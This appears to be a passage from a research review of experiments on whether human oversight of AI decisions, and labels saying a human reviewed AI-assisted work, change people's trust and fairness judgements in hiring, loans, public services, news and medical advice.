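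Another difference is that the British participants could see that a system was expensive, whereas the American job seekers read about human involvement as if it were free. In a real company, having people decide on thousands of applications would take money and time, and some applicants might prefer a quick answer.

### Do people want oversight because it corrects errors?

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment partly to find out why people value these safeguards. If applicants want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. An appeal process that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejected 10% of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%. An applicant who cared only about errors should value the appeal about three times as much in the second case.

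The job seekers valued an appeal almost equally for the best and worst systems, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3 percentage points. Human involvement raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 29 points at error rates of 10% and 20%, and by 24 points at 30%. If anything, people valued human involvement slightly less when the system made the most errors, although that drop depends on the statistical model used.

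Having an AI screen applicants first and a human decide among those who pass kept about nine-tenths of the advantage of having a human decide on everyone, even though the human never sees the applicants the AI rejects and so can't reverse those rejections. Either the job seekers cared about something other than errors, such as respect or having someone to hold responsible, or they saw the word "human" and didn't work out what the human could do. In the second case, an employer could exploit the misunderstanding by advertising a human reviewer who never sees rejected applications.

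Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that people value fair procedures partly for their own sake, but they can't rule out other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work well at a company whose system makes so many mistakes. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate (a reassurance effect). A simpler possibility is that the job seekers took "wrongly rejects about 10%" to describe the final decisions, after any human involvement, and so had no reason to expect that involvement to lower the error rate further.

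Participants in this experiment could see the error rates on the screen, which matters for the theory of alarm and reassurance. In the previous section's example, oversight alarms people because they use it to guess how unreliable a system is. Someone who already knows the error rate has much less to guess, so an experiment of this kind leaves little room for alarm. Its large positive effect for human involvement may not carry over to Kim, whose letter mentions a loan officer but not how often the system is wrong.

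The forced choice may also inflate the value of human involvement. In the Rutgers survey, only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and about half of respondents wanted no AI in the decisions the survey covered. Job seekers who wanted no AI couldn't choose that, because every option included some. "AI suggests, human decides" was the closest option, so some of its popularity may come from people who would have rejected both systems. Their choice would reflect opposition to AI rather than trust gained through oversight.

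People may feel strongly that AI should be kept safe but have a fairly weak preference about who should be in charge of it. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposals for regulating AI. Making safety the aim instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Putting government in charge instead of technology firms raised it by only about a quarter as much, and people had no clear preference between the two when the proposals concerned AI in the workplace. In Brazil, people slightly preferred to let the firms regulate themselves.

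In conjoint studies, people only say which imaginary system they would choose, and real applicants often can't choose how an employer will judge them. In Wang and colleagues' study, about 8% of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. An employer that judged its system by the number of applications would count these people as satisfied.

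## Does a human in the loop make people trust decisions about them more?

Several vignette experiments, unlike conjoint experiments, describe only one procedure to each participant, either a fully automated decision or one in which a person had a part. On the whole, ratings are clearly higher when a person makes the decision, but only slightly higher, or no higher, when a person just checks the system's decisions. Most of the experiments asked about fairness, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust.

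### When a person makes the decision

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) compared four procedures for making the same decisions. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one procedure and how public bodies would use it to decide where to send police patrols, which applicants to admit to a school, and where refugees should live.

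In one version, an official (or, for the school, an admissions board) analysed the evidence and decided without an algorithm. In another, the algorithm decided and no human could override it. In the other two, hybrid versions, the official saw the algorithm's prediction and had the final say. With high human involvement, the official also analysed every case, while with low involvement, the official usually relied on the algorithm alone.

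| Average fairness rating, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) | Policing | School places | Refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Hybrid, low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

High involvement scored highest for every task and full automation lowest. The average difference between them was 0.56 points, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had read about high involvement would give the higher rating roughly 60% of the time. The effect is modest, and even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale.

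Participants might have preferred high involvement because they expected fewer errors, so Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked them how accurate they expected each procedure to be. Expected accuracy explained a good part of the preference for high involvement over a human working alone. It did not explain the low score of full automation, which participants expected to be about as accurate as a human. People seem to object to automated decisions even when they don't expect more mistakes. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' conjoint experiment likewise did not value human involvement more when the system made more errors.

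High involvement also scored 0.31 points above a human deciding alone, but it saves no work because the official still analyses every case. Low involvement does save work, and on average it scored about the same as a human alone. For school places, however, it scored significantly below the admissions board.

A human decision-maker had a much larger effect in the 2025 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues. The 223 participants read about a city that uses AI to find homes illegally let to tourists, a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed. In the fully automated version, the system assessed an address and its output led directly to a warning letter. In the hybrid version, the system flagged the address, and a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send the letter.

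Whether a civil servant made the decision accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability and 18% of the variation in ratings of benevolence. An unplanned analysis put the figure for integrity at 24%. These are large effects for a small change to a description. Even with a civil servant, though, people on average still rated the city as slightly uncaring. On a scale from −3 to 3, average benevolence was −1.68 for full automation and −0.49 for the hybrid.

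Participants also rated the hybrid process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Yurrita and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Perceived ability could account for the whole difference in fairness, and perceived integrity could too in a separate analysis. The two explanations overlap, and the data aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. Participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so someone who liked the process may have given high marks throughout. The experiment randomly assigned whether a civil servant was involved, but not how capable participants thought the civil servant was, so it gives better evidence that human involvement raised the ratings than of why it did.

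Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, presented 2,100 people in Hungary with decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. One group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other about decisions supported by AI. People found the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy, except for investments. The difference was smaller among people who had a good understanding of AI, few privacy concerns or an open personality.

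This result is less relevant to oversight than it may seem, because an AI system that "supports" a decision may leave a person in charge, and a decision with human involvement may not use AI at all. The experiment may therefore show that Hungarians prefer people to AI for most purposes, rather than that they trust an AI system more when a person reviews its output.

### When a person only checks the system

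The earliest of the experiments with a null result, *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), gave its participants a personal stake. 579 Mechanical Turk workers read about an algorithm that awards a qualification giving access to better-paid tasks, then submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers had drawn the results at random and told participants so at the end.

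Some workers read that staff would consider the algorithm's decision case by case, while the rest read that the algorithm made the final decision. Staff review raised perceived fairness by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Getting a failing result lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points, and seeing that the algorithm made more errors for some groups than for others lowered it by 0.40.

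Careless reading probably doesn't explain this, because participants had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before continuing. The workers' own outcomes may have mattered more. The effect of staff review appeared to be about 0.4 points lower for people who failed than for people who passed, although the difference just missed statistical significance. Workers who fail may not be much reassured to hear that a person reviewed the result and left it unchanged.

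In the 2023 loan experiment, with 267 participants, Yurrita and colleagues gave the reviewer an even smaller role, checking only the low-confidence cases. Participants who read about this reviewer rated the procedural fairness of the decision to refuse Kim a loan almost the same as those who read that the process was fully automated. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which statisticians regard as moderate evidence of no effect.

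Yurrita and colleagues also looked separately at each of the seven questions behind the procedural fairness score. Oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and slightly more biased. They had not planned these comparisons, and testing many questions occasionally produces a false result, so the finding needs to be replicated. Even if it holds up, participants would be worrying about the employee rather than the software, so it would not be an alarm effect.

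Participants' written comments suggest that they gave the reviewer little weight. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more human involvement, in versions both with and without oversight. Thirteen said that a human should always make the final decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may sort decision-makers into "human" and "not human". If so, people would still see a process in which the AI system decides first as "not human", even if a person checks the decision later.

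### Why the experiments disagree

Setting the results side by side shows how closely they follow the person's role.

| Experiment | What the person did | Change in fairness compared with full automation (points on a seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | Evaluated the AI's output and decided | +1.25 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, high involvement | Analysed every case and decided | +0.56 |
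| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, low involvement | Analysed some cases, usually relied on the algorithm | +0.20 |
| *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* | Considered each of the algorithm's decisions | +0.09, not significant |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | Checked decisions when the AI had low confidence | About 0 |

Comparing different experiments is risky because they also differ in their participants, stories and questions. The best evidence that the human's role matters comes from within Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, where only the description of the official's work changed. High involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement even though the official could overrule the algorithm in both versions, so participants valued having an official who actually looked at the case.

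Research on personnel decisions suggests why. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) report in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair* that people considered decisions by algorithms less fair than identical decisions by humans because the algorithms seemed to reduce people to numbers and ignore their context. An official who studies every file can consider that context, but an employee who sees only the low-confidence cases can do so only for those cases, and a reader may assume that the employee never saw Kim's file.

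The 2020 experiment doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since its staff considered every case and still made no clear difference. However, the description left open whether staff would gather their own information and how readily they would reverse a result, so someone who has dealt with an online platform's customer service might imagine a very quick review.

Small samples also explain part of the disagreement. The 2020 estimate of 0.09 points has a margin of error of about 0.22, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.31. That range includes the 0.20-point effect of low human involvement in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment but not the 0.56-point effect of high involvement. The loan experiment had only about 130 people on each side of the comparison, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation. Its result is also consistent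 with the low-involvement effect but not the high-involvement one.

Researchers would need more than 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for low involvement. Even Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had only about 400, so their estimate of 0.20 is imprecise. These null results therefore don't rule out that a person who checks decisions helps a little, but such a person probably doesn't help as much as one who makes them. The holiday-rental experiment was also small. Its effects are far too large to dismiss as chance, but small studies that find large effects often overestimate them, and a larger repeat might well find an effect of less than 1.25 points.

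The choice of questions probably contributed to the different results, though less than one might expect. In the loan experiment, oversight improved none of the seven aspects of procedural fairness, so averaging them did not hide a benefit. In the holiday-rental experiment, participants judged the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they judged fairness, which drew their attention to the civil servant and may have enlarged the difference. But the 2020 experiment and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's both used general questions about how fair a process was, and their results still differed.

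Besides fairness, studies can measure legitimacy, as Martin and Waldman did for decisions by firms in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). An applicant might accept that a bank is entitled to decide in a certain way and still find the procedure unfair, so a reviewer could affect the two measures differently.

Each participant saw only one version of the person's role, so comparing versions side by side can't explain the contrast in the table. Such comparisons may help explain why human involvement appears to have such a strong effect in conjoint experiments.

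Task complexity may also matter. In *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, Nagtegaal (2021) asked 109 Dutch public employees to judge decisions that managers make about their staff. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, the employees considered humans fairer than algorithms for complex tasks that are difficult to quantify, and algorithms fairer for simple ones. Hybrid decisions were rated in between and did not differ reliably from human ones, but a sample of 109 is too small to reveal a modest difference.

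Complexity may therefore matter more when people choose between a human and an algorithm than when a person is added to an algorithm. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, high human involvement scored 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than full automation for all three tasks, even though predicting a pupil's success is probably harder than predicting where crime will occur. The same may not be true of very simple decisions, such as the parking permits in Horvath and colleagues' conjoint experiment.

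The loan experiment varied the stakes by telling half of the participants that Kim wanted the money for a home and the other half that it was for a holiday. Participants considered the home loan more important, but human oversight did not improve procedural fairness in either case.

### Explanations and appeals

Besides human oversight, Yurrita and colleagues varied whether Kim's bank explained the refusal and whether Kim could contest it, and both did make a difference.

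The explanation stated how much each piece of information counted for or against Kim and what would have had to change for the bank to approve the loan. It strongly improved informational fairness, which is how adequate people judge the information someone receives. Once the other features are taken into account, the explanation accounted for 22% of the remaining variation in informational fairness, and the right to contest accounted for 14% of that in procedural fairness. People who rated either kind of fairness higher also tended to consider the whole process fairer, and procedural fairness was the stronger predictor.

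These figures somewhat overstate the effects of explanations and appeals, because some of the questions are directly about them. Informational fairness includes whether Kim received a thorough explanation, so people who had just read one were almost certain to say yes. Procedural fairness includes whether Kim could have the decision corrected, and the right to contest had by far its largest effect on that question. No comparable question was specifically about human oversight. A reviewer who catches mistakes could also have made the decision seem easier to correct, but human oversight did not have that effect.

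On other questions, appeals helped less. Participants rated how far Kim could express views during the process on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 without an appeal and between −0.81 and −0.65 with one, so participants still tended to think that Kim could not really express views. Many wrote that Kim should be able to talk to someone at the bank or negotiate.

The appeal made the process seem fairer even without a human to hear it. In one version, Kim could object and send further information, and the original decision-maker would reconsider, so a fully automated refusal would go back to the AI system that made it. In the other, a different person would decide the case afresh. The two versions raised perceived procedural fairness by similar amounts. Participants seemed to find the appeal to a person more ethical, but this was another unplanned comparison.

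Kim could use either kind of appeal, but the employee who checks uncertain cases works out of Kim's sight. This could explain why promising an appeal improved ratings and promising a check did not, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

A larger German experiment also found that reasons matter a great deal. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people official letters about a refugee's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a daycare place, and a student's application to a master's programme. Half saw letters with a human signature, and the others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated.

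Some letters gave no reasons. Others said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, or described the general criteria. The most informative letters applied the criteria to the case. The mother, for example, might learn that none of the daycare centres she had chosen had a free place, or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

When the decision letter gave no reasons, people rated human decisions about 0.6 points fairer than automated ones on a seven-point scale. When the letter explained what caused the decision in the particular case, the gap shrank to 0.17 points, because the explanation raised ratings of automated decisions by about 1.2 points and of human decisions by about 0.8. The sentence about applicable regulations raised both ratings by only 0.3 to 0.4 points and did not narrow the gap.

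Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated decision with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason. In these letters, a good explanation raised scores more than a human decision-maker did, which is relevant to how organisations spend their money. The experiment did not include hybrid decisions, so it doesn't show whether adding a reviewer would raise scores further once people have a proper explanation. If a reviewer appeals to people partly because someone seems to have considered the individual case, a specific reason may already give that impression.

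Specific reasons almost eliminated the preference for human decisions in university admission, but for daycare, human decisions kept an advantage of about 0.3 points. Henning and Langenbach also found that giving the cause of a decision and saying what would have changed it worked about equally well overall. A bank that can't fully explain how its model works could therefore still tell Kim what would have led to approval.

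### Doubts about the human

Many people have doubts about human decision-makers, which may limit how much a human reviewer reassures them. In the comments from the 2020 experiment, one worker wanted human oversight to make the process fairer. Another thought the process was already reasonably fair because "there is no human error from an Amazon employee." If some people welcome a reviewer and others would rather not have one, the average effect may be close to zero even though both groups care about the reviewer.

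Comments from the loan experiment are consistent with this. Thirty-nine of the 267 participants thought using an AI system helped remove human bias, and 47 valued the speed of a process without people. Seventeen wanted the bank to take more account of individual circumstances. These wishes conflict, because an employee who can make an exception for an applicant's circumstances can also favor a friend. That may be why oversight seemed to make the process less consistent.

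Some studies have found that people prefer automation when they suspect human bias. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a 2020 survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a human university admissions committee. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser on traffic enforcement. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police.

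Newer evidence shows that just mentioning AI can make people think of human bias. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the decision, and if human recruiters did. They randomized the order of the two questions.

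Respondents who considered AI first were more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, and those who considered human recruiters first were less worried about discrimination by AI. People apparently judge each partly by comparison with the other. The university's account doesn't report the size of these changes, so they could be too small to matter much in practice.

The experiment did not test oversight, but a notice about human review mentions both decision-makers. A job applicant who reads that "AI assessed your application and a recruiter reviewed it" may start to think about the recruiter's prejudices. By the same reasoning, a notice that mentions the recruiter first might make the AI seem less threatening. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order matters, although the experiment would be inexpensive.

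People who distrust an official may still approve of that official deciding with an algorithm's help. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants had noticeably less confidence in police officers than in the other officials, and the researchers suggest that repeated abuses of police power, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may be the reason. Participants rated an officer deciding alone at 4.51, practically the same as an algorithm deciding alone, but they rated an officer who analysed every case with the algorithm's help at 5.02. People who doubt both the officer and the algorithm may still like that each can catch the other's mistakes.

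## Does saying that a human checked the work restore trust lost by disclosing AI use?

People also use AI to help produce work for others, such as news stories, medical advice and comments on a student's essay. Unlike Kim, the recipients are not waiting for a system to make a decision about them. Learning that AI was involved mostly changes their opinion of the professional or organisation responsible. A reader who discovers that a newspaper used ChatGPT may trust the newspaper less without thinking any worse of ChatGPT.

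A bank that adds a loan officer to an automated process makes the process more human. But most readers assume that a journalist wrote the news story they are reading, so learning that AI was involved makes the work seem less human than they had thought. Saying that an editor checked the story might recover some of the lost trust.

Whether the editor's check raises trust therefore depends on what the story is compared with. Readers might trust the checked story more than one they think AI produced alone, but less than one written without AI.

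### The disclosure penalty

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) contains the largest set of experiments on this subject. Its 13 experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others, and in every one people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total. It also reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, that investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

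The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. It also occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People seem to have objected to the use of AI itself. If they were only drawing conclusions from someone's choice to disclose it, a legal duty to disclose should have removed the loss.

Schilke and Reimann tested several softer disclosures, including one saying that AI had been used only for proofreading and another saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Each still lowered trust compared with not mentioning AI, so saying that a human checked the work did not fully restore trust.

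But mentioning the review may still have helped. Ober reports that trust fell with this wording but not by how much, so the loss could have been as large as with a plain disclosure or only half as large. The difference matters to a university that requires professors to disclose AI use and must decide what the notice should say.

Staying silent about AI use is also risky, because trust fell furthest when someone else revealed it, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing AI use lowers trust in a designer by 18 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. A designer who cares only about trust would do better to stay silent if the chance of exposure is below 60%, because 60% of 30 is 18. If mentioning a human check reduced the loss from disclosure to 12 points, that threshold would fall to 40%. Mentioning a check could therefore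 make disclosure the better choice for many people, even if it restores only part of the lost trust.

### Why people penalise disclosure

Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting in a proper and socially accepted way. To examine this idea more closely in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they first asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns described them in writing. Their concerns included that the practice was unusual, that it was insincere, and that the acquaintance was avoiding work.

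These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the questions suggested them. For example, participants read that "moral legitimacy" meant doing the right thing and being sincere, and then explained how the manager might have violated it, so many wrote about sincerity.

The second study was an experiment with 94 people, who imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in the director averaged 2.38, about 15% lower than the 2.81 average among those who saw no mention of AI. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no mention of AI would have more trust in the director about 63% of the time.

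With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 points, although another experiment by the same researchers found a similar pattern. People also particularly expect a manager to take personal care over a dismissal letter.

The results fit a sequence in which people find the use of AI unusual, then see the director as less committed and less authentic, and then trust the director less. Schilke and Reimann measured these judgements but did not vary them separately, so the experiment can't show that one causes the next.

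If the explanation is right, it suggests why a human check might restore only some of the trust. A manager who carefully revises a letter has put in some effort and taken responsibility for the letter. But checking a letter usually takes less effort than writing one, and it doesn't make using ChatGPT seem normal. Schilke and Reimann suggest that people could reduce the penalty by presenting AI use as standard practice, showing how much work they did and demonstrating that the result is their own, but they have not tested these remedies.

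The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes more common, although Schilke and Reimann say in an article published by the University of Arizona that this is unclear. The age of the experiments matters because a disclosure that seemed unusual in 2024 may seem much less so now.

### What readers assume about AI-written news

This research has often focused on news, partly because newsrooms have already begun labelling their use of AI. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two earlier experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether or not the story was true.

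The "AI-generated" label may lower trust so much because readers assume that no human was involved. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that most people took the label to mean that AI had done everything. When the researchers explained that AI had played only a limited part, such as making a text clearer, the penalty disappeared. Saying that a human checked the work should help if it corrects the same misunderstanding.

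A small change of wording is probably not enough to restore trust. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment on public health messages, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found no significant difference between describing a message as "edited by AI" and "generated by AI". If anything, people found the "edited" message slightly less credible. Readers may not think about what "edited" implies unless they are told.

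News audiences say they want to hear about human review. In 2024 surveys by Trusting News, an organisation that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, 92% of respondents wanted to know that a person had vetted AI-generated information, according to The Journalist's Resource. Some newsrooms cannot give that assurance. Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI* describes how the Los Angeles Times introduced AI-generated counterpoints to its opinion pieces and told readers that journalists did not review them before publication.

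But readers who want to know whether a human checked a story may not trust it more when told that one did. Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* warns that audiences may not respond to human involvement and AI labels as their survey answers suggest.

### Adding human review to a news label

The most direct test of a sentence about human review is an experiment that Trusting News conducted with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes it. Americans read stories from an invented news organisation that had used AI to transcribe interviews, analyse documents or write a first draft, which a person then revised. Some saw no label, and others saw a label stating that no AI was used. The remaining participants saw one of four disclosures:

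- AI was used.
- AI was used, and how.
- AI was used, how, and that a human had reviewed the work.
- AI was used, how, that a human had reviewed the work, and why AI was used.

Confidence in the news organisation rose as the disclosures became more informative, but it was highest among people who saw no label or the label saying that no AI was used. Mentioning human review seems to have recovered some, but not all, of the lost confidence.

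The second and third disclosures differ only in the mention of human review, so they provide better evidence than an experiment that changes the whole label. But each addition also made the label longer and more open, so readers may have appreciated the extra information regardless of its subject. A fairer test would compare the sentence about review with an equally long sentence about something else. Trusting News also describes the overall rise in confidence but doesn't report how much came from human review alone.

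People were less likely to notice the shortest label. Those who missed it should have responded like people who saw no label, which would have made the short label look less harmful than it was. So the greater confidence in organisations with longer labels can't simply come from readers missing the disclosure of AI use.

The average penalty in this experiment was small. Disclosing AI transcription or document analysis caused a slight but statistically significant fall in the news organisation's perceived trustworthiness. The fall for AI-written first drafts was not statistically significant, although drafting is arguably a bigger use of AI. In a second experiment, with articles from Swissinfo and USA Today, a detailed disclosure that AI had translated the article made almost no difference to trust. A familiar newspaper that discloses using AI for a routine job may therefore lose little trust,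 which leaves little to restore.

Readers of real news stories reacted less favourably. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added AI disclosures to their stories and invited readers to take a survey. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted content, and most of the disclosures mentioned this. Of the respondents, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, while 30% said it made them more likely to.

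These readers chose to answer a survey about AI, and Trusting News suspects that many had unusually strong feelings about it. Thirty percent thought news organisations should never use AI, and a human review is unlikely to win them over. The survey also had no comparison group that saw the same disclosure without the mention of human review, so that mention may have prevented an even worse reaction.

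### When more detail lowers trust

A smaller experiment from January 2026 seems to contradict the finding that detail helps. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed the results of the 34 who had noticed the disclosures. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read eight articles with a one-line disclosure of AI use, while the other read eight with a detailed disclosure. The detailed version stated that a human had reviewed the article, listed the work AI had done and gave an email address for reporting errors.

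| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed, with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed disclosure significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles but made no difference to trust in political ones. Willingness to subscribe fell most clearly when the detailed disclosure described heavy use of AI. Only four of the 18 people in that group (22%) were willing to subscribe, and with so few people, a couple of different answers would change that percentage noticeably.

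The experiment can't show that human review caused the drop, because the detailed disclosure also revealed more about the AI. In the version with light AI use, the one-line disclosure mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. The journalist's approval may have reassured readers, but less than the list of what AI had done put them off.

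That could explain the conflict with the Trusting News experiment, which added human review to a label that already explained how AI was used. That experiment is better evidence about the effect of mentioning human review, while the one by Prajod and colleagues is closer to a comparison of short and long notices. A newsroom could mention its editor in one line without listing every task it gave to AI, but neither experiment tested that version.

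Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure and 11 preferred the single line. Those who chose the detailed version valued its openness, and some missed the assurance of human approval when they saw only the short one. Readers can want this information and still trust an article less after reading it. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) adds that people may scroll past a long disclosure, which then gives only an illusion of transparency. Many participants suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail, but few may open it. In the second Trusting News experiment, fewer than half of participants noticed a disclosure that appeared only when they moved the cursor over it.

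How a newsroom displays the human's work can also mislead readers. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 people several displays of what humans and AI had each contributed to a news article. A timeline organised by task made articles written mostly by AI seem more human, while one organised by role made AI's contribution to mostly human articles seem larger. A newsroom could therefore regain trust by choosing a display that exaggerates the human's share, without its editors checking anything more carefully.

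Kusters and colleagues explain that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act exempts human-reviewed content from its disclosure requirement, so a newsroom that reviews its AI-assisted articles may be able to leave AI out of the notice. This would avoid the loss of trust that comes with disclosing AI use, but it would also withhold information that most readers want, and the newsroom would risk losing more trust if somebody else revealed the practice.

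### Medical advice and public health

Patients usually have more at stake than news readers, and much of what they want is the doctor's judgement. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people were less resistant to medical AI when a physician kept the final decision. Similarly, Pew's 2026 survey found that more Americans were open to AI in health care with human review than without it.

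The resistance comes partly from a worry that AI will overlook what is different about a particular patient. A physician who makes the decision may ease that worry more than one who only approves the AI's answer, as with the officials in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment.

Newer studies of written medical advice are less encouraging. In two experiments, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed a total of 2,280 people identical advice labelled as coming from a physician, AI, or both. People rated the advice labelled as coming from both as less reliable and less empathetic than the advice labelled as coming from a physician alone, and were less willing to follow advice when they believed AI was involved.

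In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) also varied who seemed to have written medical advice. According to their summary, quoted by Glessmer (2025), people rated AI-generated answers as highly as doctors' answers or higher, but placed more trust in answers that they thought came from a doctor. Describing the author as a doctor assisted by AI did not significantly improve people's ratings.

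These results don't necessarily conflict with the 2019 finding. "Doctor assisted by AI" doesn't specify who did most of the work, so a patient might imagine a doctor glancing at a chatbot's answer before sending it. In Longoni and colleagues' study, the physician clearly made the final decision. Reis and colleagues' main result also concerns a different comparison, between joint advice and advice from a physician working alone. People could prefer an AI supervised by a doctor to an unsupervised AI and still want a doctor who doesn't use AI.

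A label can produce too much trust, which is the "overtrust" in the title. A doctor's name does harm when it persuades a patient to follow wrong advice that the doctor hasn't corrected.

Public health messages are less personal, and the institution's reputation may matter more for them than a named reviewer. In December 2024, Long and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four real messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made them without AI. Some participants saw a label disclosing AI use alongside each message. Others were told only afterwards that the CDC had reportedly used AI for such messages and decided not to disclose it.

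Disclosing the AI use at the start made the messages 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale. People who saw this early disclosure also had about 17% lower odds of answering a question about the content correctly, a drop of roughly three percentage points in the share of correct answers. But it did little or no damage to the CDC's credibility. People who learned about the AI later rated the agency 0.50 points less trustworthy than those who knew from the start.

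No version of the CDC experiment mentioned a human reviewer, so it can't show whether doing so would have made the messages more credible. Readers can find a message less credible without losing trust in the institution behind it, as they did in this experiment. A sentence such as "A CDC doctor checked this message" might therefore improve the message's credibility more than trust in the CDC, because the agency had lost little trust.

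### Compared with AI alone and with a person alone

Studies suggest that people trust AI-assisted work less than work done without AI, even when they are told a human checked it. Schilke and Reimann found this in professional work, Trusting News in news, and Reis and colleagues in medical advice. All three compared people who saw different descriptions, so the results don't depend on participants predicting their own reactions. There is weaker evidence that people trust human-checked work more than work done by AI alone.

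The best evidence for an improvement over AI alone comes from the Trusting News labels and from Longoni and colleagues' work on medical decisions. But Shekar and colleagues' result shows that a doctor's involvement does not automatically improve how people see AI-assisted advice. The person's role probably also matters, as it does when AI helps make decisions about people.

To find out whether mentioning a human check alarms readers, researchers need to compare the notice "AI wrote this story and an editor checked it" with "AI wrote this story". If readers trust the checked story less than one made without AI, the cause could be the AI rather than the check, because the notice discloses both. In the Trusting News experiment, confidence was higher with human review than without it, which suggests that the review reassured people.

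The shortfall also depends on what people assume about unlabelled work. In the CDC experiment, unlabelled messages were about as credible as messages labelled as made without AI. Trusting News likewise found that confidence was highest when there was no label or a "no AI" label. Participants apparently assumed that a person had done the work if no label said otherwise.

Readers may not always assume that a story is entirely human-written when it doesn't mention AI. Almost all the participants in Prajod and colleagues' 2026 study already believed that journalists use AI. Once people expect AI to have helped with every story, leaving out a disclosure will no longer make a story seem more trustworthy. A story with a notice about an editor's review could then compare well with one that discloses nothing, even if the review reassures readers no more than it does now.

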